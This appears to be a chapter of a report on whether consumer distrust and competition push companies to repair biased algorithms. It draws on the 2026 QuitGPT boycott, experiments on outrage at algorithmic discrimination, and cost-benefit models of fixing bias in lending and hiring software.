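The largest recent test of whether distrust drives users away from an AI product was about military use, not bias. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use its chatbot, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which contained similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT.

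ChatGPT worked as well on Saturday as it had on Friday, so anyone who left over the deal was giving up a product that still served them well. The episode is useful because a customer favoured by a biased system would have to do the same to leave it.

On Saturday, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, compared with a typical daily increase of 9%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), which used Sensor Tower data. New American downloads fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Claude's downloads rose by 51% on Saturday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by Monday Claude was the most popular app in the United States across all phones.

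People left ChatGPT, and they also complained. Its one-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday and doubled again on Sunday. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted the company had rushed the announcement and said it would amend the contract to exclude domestic surveillance of Americans. A company can evidently respond to angry customers before it knows how many it has permanently lost.

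A percentage increase in uninstalls doesn't show how many people left, and someone who deletes an app can still use the website or reinstall the app a week later. QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Tech Newsday notes that this included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website. Even if all 1.5 million had left, they would have been about one in 600 of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported that February.

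By June, ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users, faster than any other app, while public sentiment towards AI was getting worse (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). QuitGPT was still active that month. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes its members' worries about OpenAI's power and influence.

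ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from over 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% at the end of May, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). Because the market was growing quickly, OpenAI could lose share and still gain users, so the decline in share alone doesn't show that a boycott succeeded.

The boycott may also explain only a small part of the lost share. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. By the end of May, Gemini had 27.7% of the market and Claude had 10.3%, according to *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the Sensor Tower figures. The public quarrel was mainly about Anthropic and OpenAI, so many people who moved to Gemini probably had other reasons. The protest may have brought Claude some lasting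 gains, but Similarweb, another research firm, warned at the time that other factors could have contributed to Claude's downloads.

Leaving ChatGPT was also unusually easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 fairly tech-savvy users, found that people routinely used two or three AI assistants. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 had come from ChatGPT. Someone who already has Claude on their phone can delete ChatGPT in seconds and lose very little. To leave a mortgage lender that he learns favours men, a man would have to apply elsewhere, perhaps pay a penalty, and risk a worse rate.

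## Whether consumers can notice the unfairness and blame the company

In the experiments on biased AI, researchers usually told participants how each group fared, so participants hardly had to look for the bias. Real customers normally see only their own result. Before they can leave a company over its bias, they have to discover the bias and decide that the company is to blame.

### How many results it takes to see a gap

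Suppose a biased lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, while a fair one would approve 60% of both. A woman learns little from being rejected, because her chance of rejection is 50% at the biased lender and 40% at the fair one. If she previously thought there was a 20% chance that her lender was biased, she should now raise that to about 24%. A man learns nothing from his own results, however many times he applies, because his chances are the same at both lenders.

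To detect the gap, somebody has to compare many applicants. By convention, researchers want a study to have 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual approvals vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the gap. So 385 men and 385 women would have to pool their results to detect the 10-point gap. Halving the gap to 5 points roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,530 in each group. For the lender that approves 60% of men and 42% of women, 118 in each group would be enough. If only 50 men and 50 women compared their letters from the lender with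 the 10-point gap, they would have about a 17% chance of detecting it.

These figures assume the men and women are alike in everything else that matters to a lender. They usually aren't, and separating the effect of sex from that of income or credit history requires more people, as well as more information than a rejection letter contains.

### Who could collect the results

The lender has every decision on file, but it may not know which applicants are women, because US rules have long barred lenders from asking about sex or race for most loans other than mortgages. It could estimate both from names and addresses, but it has little reason to while nobody is complaining, and a written finding of bias could become evidence in a lawsuit.

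Outside auditors must either get the company's permission or submit invented applications and record the answers. Some published audits have led companies to fix their algorithms. But companies usually treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and a lender might regard several hundred invented applications as fraud.

Regulators can demand the data if they have the legal power and want to use it. Colorado and New York now require companies to show that their pricing systems don't discriminate, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026). Even then, an audit can miss discrimination. One common test checks whether an innocent-looking factor is standing in for race. The auditor fits a statistical model to the prices twice, once with race and once without, and sees how much the weight on the other factor changes. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that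 change treats the two models as independent, although both use the same prices. This exaggerates the uncertainty, so a real change can look like chance.

Huang and Hooker applied the usual formula and a corrected one to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none. The corrected one showed a statistically significant change at all 34, and at 16 the change was large enough to count as a formal failure. In a separate test, every insurer charged $34 to $158 a year more in minority zip codes than in white ones with comparable risk. The lower figure is less than $3 a month, which a driver is unlikely to notice in a bill. Huang and Hooker had data on zip codes rather than individual drivers and had to estimate race, so they present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a verdict on any insurer.

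Customers can also pool what they know. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) recounts how Apple Card users noticed in 2019 that the card gave women lower credit limits than men whose finances were no better. Credit limits are unusually easy to compare because a husband and wife can show each other theirs. Complaints about rejections are much harder to use. A website that collected 385 complaints from each sex would have 770 rejections and no approvals, so nobody could calculate an approval rate.

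### Assuming that software is neutral

Even if the gap becomes public, people may not see it as bias when software produced it. In *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people were less likely to see a gender or racial disparity as biased if an algorithm had made the decisions than if a person had. People assume that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone, regardless of who they are. This held for both the general population and members of stigmatised groups, who have the most reason to be suspicious. Bonezzi and Ostinelli add that the belief makes people less willing to act against a possibly discriminatory result and more willing to endorse stereotypes. People may turn to stereotypes because, if they think the software is neutral and it still rejects more women, they conclude that the women themselves are the reason.

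*Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies of the assumption that algorithms discriminate less than people do. The assumption is probably true of some algorithms, but customers also apply it to algorithms that are no fairer than the people they replace.

More recent experiments tested whether people can spot bias in a system's training data. In three experiments for *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar showed 769 people versions of a prototype they had built to classify facial expressions. In some versions, the training pictures paired happiness with white faces and sadness with Black ones. In others, one race was missing. Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They did notice when the system itself performed worse on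 Black faces than on white ones.

This partly supports the market claim, because it suggests that people recognise unequal results when they can see them. But customers rarely see the training data or other people's results. Even when researchers supply the results, some people fail to notice the inequality, as many did in Utz's first loan experiment.

The third facial-expression experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People seem to notice sooner when a system portrays their own group badly than when it does this to another group. If so, advantaged users are the least likely to notice, and their departure would put the most pressure on the company.

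Disadvantaged people don't always feel wronged. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *When fairness feels different* describes an experiment in which managers relied on algorithms and participants got measurably unfair treatment. Women were consistently less likely than men to feel unfairly treated. This was a side finding, but it is a bad sign for a theory that relies on people complaining.

A company could teach its customers to look out for bias, but they might dislike the experience. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness* describes a tool that coached people to write more inclusive instructions for an AI image generator. The coaching made them more aware of bias, but they found the tool more frustrating to use than the version without coaching.

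### Preferring not to know

People who gain from a bias may also avoid finding out about it. In the classic experiment on this, published in 2007 by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When they could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, participants still knew that they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what the stranger would get. The $6 option was equally likely to hurt the stranger, as before, or to be better for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. Among those whose $6 option did hurt the stranger, 38% chose the equal split, roughly half the share in the first version.

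The groups were small, with 19 people choosing in the first version and 32 in the second, but later studies have confirmed the pattern. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Being able to avoid this information lowered generous behaviour by about 16 percentage points.

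Peter, whose investment app earned him more than it earned Maria, is in a similar position. He would have to look up women's returns himself, and he might not like what he found. Unlike Dana's participants, he didn't choose the other person's return and can't change it, so he has less guilt to avoid but also less reason to look. Either way, he may not look, so studies that show people men's and women's returns probably overstate how often someone like him would object in ordinary life.

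### Less outrage at software than at people

Even people who know about the bias and accept that it is unfair may not be very angry. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, most of them about a company that hired almost no women. Participants typically read that an audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave women lower ratings.

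In the second study, of 804 Americans, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a person had discriminated against women and 61 when the algorithm had done the same harm to the same women. Participants were hardly indifferent to the algorithm's discrimination, but they thought it was less motivated by prejudice than the person's (59 against 75), and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

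The first 240 participants in that study showed no significant difference, and the researchers then recruited more. Adding people after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, but they registered the extension in advance, and five further studies found the same effect for discrimination by race, age or sex, including one with 1,503 people in Britain. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, while for women the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). This exploratory comparison suggests that the group the bias favours may be at least as ready to excuse it as the group it harms.

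Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the algorithm caused less outrage than the person did, and the difference was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. If that holds elsewhere, better public understanding of AI won't necessarily increase the pressure on companies.

People's outrage at a biased algorithm depends partly on the motive they see behind it, even when the software is the same. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm came from a company run by men and known for treating women badly, and others that it came from one run by women that paid both sexes equally. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 in the first group and 4.96 in the second. A company could therefore reduce anger over a biased product by publicising how diverse its programmers are.

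An experiment on loans suggests the opposite. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants loan applicants and predictions of whether each applicant would repay. The predictions were identical, but some participants thought they came from a human analyst and others thought they came from a statistical model. People judged the model less fair than the analyst, and the gap was more likely to widen when the mistakes were biased against women. They rated a biased analyst about as well as an unbiased model.

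The two sets of results may be compatible, because Bigman and colleagues mainly measured anger while Mok and colleagues measured fairness. Somebody can think that a computer should not judge loan applicants and still not be furious with it, since it has no malice. But in the one study where Bigman and colleagues reported perceived fairness, they found no difference between the person and the algorithm. Mok and colleagues' participants also watched the mistakes happen one applicant at a time, which may have made the model look incompetent. Mok and colleagues' result is more encouraging for the market claim, because customers might leave a lender they consider unfair even if they aren't angry.

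### Whether the company gets the blame

Being less angry at an algorithm doesn't have to mean being less angry at the company that uses it. Bigman and colleagues' ratings of the company, all from 0 to 100, give a mixed picture:

| Rating of the company | It used an algorithm | It used a person |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage before participants learned of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
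| Negative evaluation for discriminating | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Positive evaluation for hiring many women | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| Liability for intentional discrimination (men only) | 49.1 | 66.6 |

Participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. News of discrimination then raised their outrage less than it did for the company with a human recruiter. But outrage at the two companies ended up about equal, and chance could explain the small remaining difference. So a company that blames its software may not escape much of the anger.

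A company that uses an algorithm has more to gain in court from the belief that software has no motive. The researchers asked only men about liability, because they wanted the view of people whom the discrimination hadn't harmed. The men's answer is reasonable for the question asked, which was about intent, since a company can use a biased algorithm without intending to discriminate. But as US agencies limit themselves to pursuing intentional discrimination, that belief becomes more useful to companies that use algorithms.

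The fourth row shows that companies got less credit for hiring many women when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. Participants also evaluated the algorithm's company more negatively for it (28.2 against 20.2). Neither company had repaired an earlier bias, so this doesn't directly test how customers would respond to a repair. Still, a manager who hopes to win customers back by fixing the software may get less credit than expected.

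Some customers may even dislike the repair of an unfair algorithm. Lima and colleagues found that conservatives and White participants rated an algorithm that prioritised marginalised groups as badly as a discriminatory one. Removing an error differs from prioritising a group, but customers whom the error favoured might not see the difference if their approval rate falls.

In one experiment by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, an investment company lost its customers' money because of a mistake. Participants rated the company 4.55 on average if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a financial manager had, where higher is better. When there was no mistake, the ratings were about the same whether the company relied on algorithms or people (5.55 and 5.31).

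They also measured behaviour by letting participants who had earned $1.50 give some of it to charity through an electronics retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. Participants gave about 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if the managers had. The sums are small and the retailer had apologised, but participants were giving up real money.

However, people were less forgiving of more humanlike software. When the investment program was named Charles, opinion of the company fell almost as low as it did after a human mistake. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports Srinivasan's advice that companies should prepare for harsher reactions if their software has a name and personality. In an experiment about offensive posts on Twitter, opinion of the company was about the same whether a machine-learning algorithm (4.21) or human employees (4.20) were responsible,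 but higher when it was an ordinary algorithm (4.76). Most current AI products learn from data and many have human names, so companies may not be able to count on consumers being more lenient toward software than toward people.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Bigman and colleagues, who described their algorithm as self-learning and still found less outrage. Describing the algorithm as humanlike rather than machinelike made it seem more prejudiced but did not change the level of outrage. Perhaps people judge a brand that has let them down differently from an act of discrimination.

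In one of Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments, participants judged a university that had wrongly rejected hundreds of qualified Asian American applicants. If the mistake was in the applicants' test scores, participants thought better of the university when an algorithm had made it (4.46) than when employees had (3.99). If the mistake was in rating applicants' likability and courage, they thought better of the university when employees had made it (4.28) than when an algorithm had (3.76). People may feel that software shouldn't judge courage at all. If so, they would blame a lender with biased software less than an employer whose software scores personality.

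A company can soften consumers' reaction to an algorithm's mistake without fixing the algorithm. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, in *When Algorithms Go Bad*, advise managers to tell consumers when other technology supervises the algorithm, because consumers then react less negatively to a mistake. Customers are right to be reassured if the supervision catches biased decisions, but not if it only catches crashes.

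### When distrust spreads to other companies

People may forgive an algorithm more easily than a person and still draw wider conclusions from its failure. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of care the state had cut from 56 to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely a second algorithm or person, doing the same job in Kentucky, was to miscalculate. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

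People seem to generalise more about algorithms than about people because they think algorithms are all much the same. In another study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than they rated people who do the same work (5.60 against 4.46), and this explained most of the difference in how far they generalised. Those who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much.

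Market discipline requires the biased company to lose customers to a better one. A scandal can make people suspicious of systems they had never thought about, but someone who thinks every lender's software is equally bad has no reason to switch lenders.

Suppose ten lenders of equal size share a market, and 1,000 people stop borrowing after one lender turns out to be biased. Each customer is worth $100 a year. If they all blame the biased lender, it loses 1,000 customers, or $100,000 a year, and a $30,000 repair that brings them back would pay for itself within four months. If they blame lenders' software in general, the biased lender loses only about 100 customers, or $10,000 a year, and the same repair would take three years to pay for itself. The other nine lenders, which lose the remaining 900 customers, would also benefit from the repair, but they can't make it because the software isn't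 theirs.

A lender that was fair all along also loses. It spent money testing its software and still lost 100 customers because of another lender's scandal, so it has less reason to pay for testing next year. The problem is smaller in a concentrated market. A biased lender with 60% of the customers would bear about $60,000 of the loss and would still want to make the repair. Ten small lenders could also agree on a common standard and share the cost of enforcing it, though each would be tempted to let the others pay.

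Longoni and colleagues studied government systems, which people can't usually choose between, and measured people's expectations rather than their behaviour. Customers who compare banks every year might be better at distinguishing between banks. In a further study, people who read that the algorithms had little in common generalised no more from algorithms than from humans. A fair lender could therefore protect itself by explaining how its software differs from its rivals', if customers believe the explanation.

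## When lost customers make a repair worth paying for

Even if customers find out about a bias, blame the right company and leave, a company that cares only about profit will still weigh its losses against the cost of a repair. Whether the repair is worth paying for depends on how many people leave, who pays for the product and whether the company profits from the disparity.

### The company's calculation

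If a company leaves a biased system alone, it can expect to lose

chance of exposure and blame × users who would then leave × profit per user

A repair pays for itself only if this expected loss exceeds the cost of the repair plus any profit from the disparity.

A hypothetical app has one million users, each worth $60 in future profit, and favours 80% of them. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the public will learn of the bias and blame the company for it. A repair costs $1 million and would prevent any users from leaving because of the bias. For now, we assume that the company earns nothing from the disparity itself.

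| Favoured users who would leave | Disadvantaged users who would leave | Profit lost if exposed | Expected loss | Does the repair pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $2.16 million | $216,000 | No |
| 10% | 10% | $6 million | $600,000 | No |
| 20% | 10% | $10.8 million | $1.08 million | Just |
| 2% | 80% | $10.56 million | $1.056 million | Just |

If 2% of favoured users and 10% of disadvantaged users would leave, the repair would be worth paying for only if the company thought exposure was at least about 46% likely. Favoured users outnumber the others by four to one, so losing 1% of them costs four times as much as losing 1% of disadvantaged users. But in the loan experiments, favoured players showed no clear tendency to leave a biased bank, so 2% seems more realistic than 20%. Even if 20% of favoured users would leave, the repair isn't worth paying for if the disparity earns the company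 more than 10 cents per favoured user.

This calculation leaves out people who leave without ever hearing about the bias. Disadvantaged users often get a worse product, and the loan experiments suggest that poor results drive people away more than unfairness does. If poor results alone would drive away 10% of the app's 200,000 disadvantaged users, the company loses $1.2 million, and the repair pays for itself even if nobody distrusts the app. The wish to keep customers satisfied may therefore do more to correct bias than distrust does, provided the company works out why these people are leaving.

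The company can also wait and make the repair only if the bias becomes public. Suppose 20% of favoured users would leave, but half of everyone who left would come back after a repair. Exposure would then cost $1 million for the repair and $5.4 million in lost profit. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of waiting is $640,000, less than the $1 million cost of repairing now. Waiting is cheaper unless more than about 83% of those who leave would never return.

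For years, many companies waited for a public problem before testing their AI products for fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build these products. In the early studies, many participants said they had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often responding to a public incident or a colleague's urging. Some were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Studies published since 2023 more often find established testing procedures, so at least some companies no longer wait for a public problem before they test.

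### When the harmed person isn't the buyer

Job and loan applicants can't take their business away from a software developer they never paid. The same is true of tenants whose landlord buys screening software to avoid missed rent, and of patients whose hospital buys software to decide who needs extra care. The software can do what its buyer paid for and still treat some applicants or patients unfairly. A rejected tenant may not know which company produced their screening score.

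*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that built fraud-detection software for money-transfer companies. Government auditors wanted the software to be as strict as possible, while the companies didn't want it to flag almost every client. The team's technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric", and the team gave in to the companies.

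In this case, the customer was a money-transfer company, which loses business when it blocks honest clients, so its interests partly protected the people who might be wrongly accused. But none of those people took part in the negotiations, which weren't about fairness. A company that wants fewer false alarms overall may not care if most of the remaining ones fall on immigrants.

Evidence from finance suggests that companies suffer much less when they harm people they don't do business with. Armour, Mayer and Polo's *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) examines how companies' market value changed when British regulators announced penalties against them. The reputational loss, meaning the fall in value that the penalties didn't explain, was nearly nine times the fine. But companies suffered this loss when they had harmed customers or investors, not third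 parties. The cases involved financial misconduct in general, so they are only an indirect guide to biased software. Still, a rejected job applicant is a third party to the company that made the screener. In a VoxEU column, the researchers argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties.

Legal risk to buyers can make a repair worth paying for even when the people harmed, such as job applicants, pay the developer nothing. Suppose 20 employers each save $200,000 a year with a biased résumé screener, but each has a 2% chance per year of facing a discrimination claim that would cost it $3 million. The expected cost of $60,000 a year wouldn't make an employer give up the screener, but each should be willing to pay up to that much more per year for an equally good one without the bias. Together they would pay up to $1.2 million a year, enough to justify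 a $1 million repair. If weaker enforcement reduced the chance of a claim to 0.5%, they would pay at most $300,000 a year, and the repair would take more than three years to pay for itself.

This requires that the law hold employers responsible for the software's decisions and that rejected applicants can discover the bias. Employers also need to be able to tell a fair screener from one that is only advertised as fair. Some leading companies now include fairness criteria when they buy AI tools, according to Deng and colleagues, who also found that regulation is a powerful way to win support for fairness work inside companies. But in finance, human resources and healthcare, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement without providing the staff or expertise to do it. A buyer mainly worried about lawsuits may be satisfied with a certificate of fairness.

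A buyer's reputation matters more when the people it makes decisions about are also its customers. A supermarket that unfairly rejects thousands of local applicants might lose some of them as shoppers, but a company that sells industrial pumps doesn't face this risk.

### Prejudice that costs money and disparities that make it

The best-known economic argument that competition reduces discrimination comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), and it doesn't require customers to notice or object. Becker treated prejudice as a taste that people pay to indulge. A lender that dislikes women and turns away creditworthy ones gives up the profit on their loans, and an unprejudiced rival can earn it by lending to them. The prejudiced lender can survive only if its owners accept lower profits, and strong competition may not leave them enough profit to give up.

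Becker's argument doesn't apply to a disparity that raises profit. Huang and Hooker cite a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an algorithm that showed ads for science and engineering careers to fewer women than men. The algorithm tried to get the most views for the money, without targeting either sex. Women's views cost more because other advertisers were competing for them, so competition caused the disparity. A company that wanted to show the ads equally to men and women would have had to pay more.

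In interviews reported in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), people who work with AI said that profit targets in sectors such as finance and insurance influence the models' bias. They also said a model built to maximise profit may miss a fairness problem that a person would notice. Profit could lead a company to charge some customers more just because they are less likely to leave.

This may be happening with American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee many of these loans, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others, which removes much of the lender's reason to charge riskier borrowers more. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) still found that Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, at an estimated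 cost to minority borrowers of more than $450 million a year. Lenders that relied on financial technology had about the same gaps as other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on some FHA loans.

A plausible explanation is that lenders charge more to borrowers who shop around less. Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo (2019) found that mortgage rates varied widely among borrowers with similar finances and loans. Rates near the top of the range were more than half a percentage point higher than those near the bottom, equivalent to about $7,500 in upfront costs on an average loan. Much of this variation was between customers of the same lender, and it was greatest among people with low credit scores or little wealth. A fairer rival can't easily win these customers with a lower rate if they never ask it for a quote, and it may earn more by copying their lender's pricing.

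Later work suggests that discrimination in this market is smaller. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential data on applications from 2018 and 2019. They found unexplained gaps in interest rates of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or about $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants, but differences in credit scores, debts and other risks explained most of the gap. The unexplained part was about 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in a well-known study of the early 1990s. Bartlett and colleagues had estimated rejection gaps of 7 to 10 points, but they did not account for credit scores.

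Bhutta and colleagues also tested whether unexplained rejections were more common where lenders had more market power and were therefore freer to discriminate. They found no clear evidence of this. The result doesn't support Becker's argument, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because the gaps were too small for competition to reduce much. The researchers attribute the improvement since the 1990s to better compliance with fair-lending laws. They note that the mortgage market may be uniquely regulated and scrutinised, so it can't show what competition would achieve alone.

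A gap of $2 a month is easy for customers to miss but can still be profitable for a lender. If 100,000 customers each paid an extra $2 a month, the lender would earn an extra $2.4 million a year. A repair would be worthwhile to the lender only if it prevented at least that much in lost business each year, plus enough to cover its own cost. Each customer would save only $24 a year by leaving, which might not be worth the paperwork.

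*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* simulated a market in which companies set separate prices for people with high, middle and low incomes, who differed in how strongly they reacted to prices and how much they cost to serve. Here too, free competition left some groups more likely than others to go without the product. A tax that took more profit from the less fair companies raised fairness, measured by how equally the groups took part in the market, by up to 16%. But the simulated customers cared only about price and quality, so the simulation can't show whether distrust would have the same effect.

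A company might repair the part of its system that estimates risk and still charge unfair prices. Huang and Hooker cite insurance research which found that fair cost estimates don't necessarily lead to fair prices. The insurer may then adjust its prices according to how customers respond, which can bring the disparity back.

Customers' own prejudice can also make discrimination profitable, as Becker recognised. Suppose an app for finding plumbers ranks them by how likely customers are to book them. If some customers avoid plumbers with foreign names, the software ranks those plumbers lower. The biased ranking might lead to a booking in 31% of searches, compared with 30% for a fair ranking. With 100,000 searches a month and a commission of $10 per booking, the company would lose $10,000 a month by correcting the ranking. A rival that refused to discriminate would get fewer bookings, so market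 pressure works against the repair in this case.

Customers who leave because of a repair aren't necessarily prejudiced. If the repair made the million-user app slightly worse for the people it used to favour, and 2% of them left, the company would lose $960,000. This would nearly double the cost of the repair, and unlike the loss from a scandal, it wouldn't depend on an event with a 10% chance of happening.

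### Which groups companies choose to test

A company has to look for a disparity before it can repair it, and the same commercial reasoning affects where it looks. Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They asked seven of the teams to plan tests comparing how well their systems worked for different groups of people. Every team thought of more groups than it could test at once, so it had to choose.

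Some practitioners wanted to start with the people who would be harmed most seriously. They couldn't measure the harm, so they had to guess, and many teams had no process for asking the people affected. One scientist suggested multiplying the harm to a group by its share of users. By that rule, a group that makes up 1% of users has to suffer ten times as much as a group that makes up 10% to get the same priority. A company that counts lost customers would set similar priorities.

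Teams also favoured groups that were easy to help. One participant mentioned British English as a problem the team could fix quickly, but realised later in the workshop that British speakers were not the people most likely to get bad service. Others prioritised groups they already had data about. Companies often restrict the collection of personal information such as race to protect privacy, so teams lack the data to compare groups. Some considered asking colleagues for it, although a technology company's employees may be quite unlike its users.

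Fear of bad publicity influenced practitioners, which is encouraging for the market claim. They imagined newspaper headlines about their products, and a chatbot developer hoped to catch offensive replies before users made them go viral. One participant gave speakers of African American English a high priority partly for this reason, so concern about the brand can direct attention to a group that has suffered discrimination. But Madaio and colleagues point out that this concern favours people who use social media and can publicise their complaints. An elderly patient whom hospital software wrongly ranks as healthy probably won't publicise the error online.

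Finally, teams considered which groups mattered to the business. Almost every team's company released its products in the most valuable markets first. One product manager worried that if a tool made people more productive, speakers of a low-priority language who got it two years later would fall further behind. These workshops involved only a few teams, mostly working on language software, and the participants were planning tests rather than running them. The workshops are better evidence of how practitioners reason about priorities than of what companies eventually do.

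Newer studies suggest that companies still often put other goals ahead of fairness. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Start-ups struggle even more than large companies, because they are trying to survive and rarely have staff for this work. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners, found that fairness frequently came after the model's effectiveness, delivery deadlines and product features. Only five put fairness ahead of features or tried to balance the two.

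Deng and colleagues also found that many practitioners appeal to customer trust and the company's reputation when they ask managers for money. Several studies report that teams became more willing to invest when customers showed concrete interest, for example by asking for systems that could explain their decisions. Companies can respond to customers before any of them leave, but customers have to ask for fairness specifically. In a 2022 survey that the review describes, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public gave more weight to safety and privacy. If the survey is right, customer pressure may lead a company to protect people's data before it checks whether it treats them equally.

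### Repairing the image instead

Making its system fair is only one way for a company to win back customers after a scandal. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which organisations adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, without doing much about the harm. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Since these measures often contradict one another, a company that tries 20 of them has a good chance of finding one that its system passes.

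*Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies do after their reputation suffers, using data breaches and about 2,700 other episodes of bad news, including news about companies' social conduct. The table shows how affected companies changed compared with others.

| Response | After a data breach | After other bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable giving | $700,000 to $1.49 million more a year | $980,000 to $1.85 million more a year |
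| Political contributions | Higher | Higher |
| Investment in IT security | Higher | No clear change |
| Employees' pay | $600 to $1,200 more per person a year | No clear change |
| Advertising | No clear change | No clear change |

Companies that sell directly to consumers increased their spending on social causes more than other companies did. This suggests that consumer pressure influences managers, but also that they may respond with donations that don't help the people the company harmed.

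The study doesn't show that companies donated instead of fixing the problem. After data breaches, they invested in both charity and security. Better IT security wouldn't have solved most of the other problems, and the researchers didn't measure whether companies fixed those in some other way. The pay rises are a more hopeful sign, because companies raised pay only when a breach had exposed employees' records. They directed this response at the people affected, whom they needed to keep.

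A cheap gesture is most attractive when few customers leave. Suppose the million-user app's bias has become public, and the company can either make the $1 million repair, which wins everyone back, or spend $200,000 on a campaign that wins back two-thirds:

| Profit at risk | Net gain from repair | Net gain from campaign |
|---|---|---|
| $2.16 million (2% of favoured users leave) | $1.16 million | $1.24 million |
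| $10.8 million (20% of favoured users leave) | $9.8 million | $7 million |

If most favoured users stay, the company does slightly better with the campaign than with the repair, and it also keeps any profit from the disparity. If many leave, the company loses too many of them under the campaign and should pay for the repair. Favoured users' reactions therefore affect both whether the company responds and whether its response helps anyone.

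### Where market pressure works best

Market pressure is most likely to get an unfair algorithm repaired when the repair is cheap and the people who get worse service are paying customers who can easily switch. If repairing the million-user app cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, the repair would pay for itself even if only 2% of favoured users and 10% of disadvantaged ones would leave after a scandal. Free fairness-testing software may lower the cost of more repairs to this level, since developers no longer have to build every test themselves.

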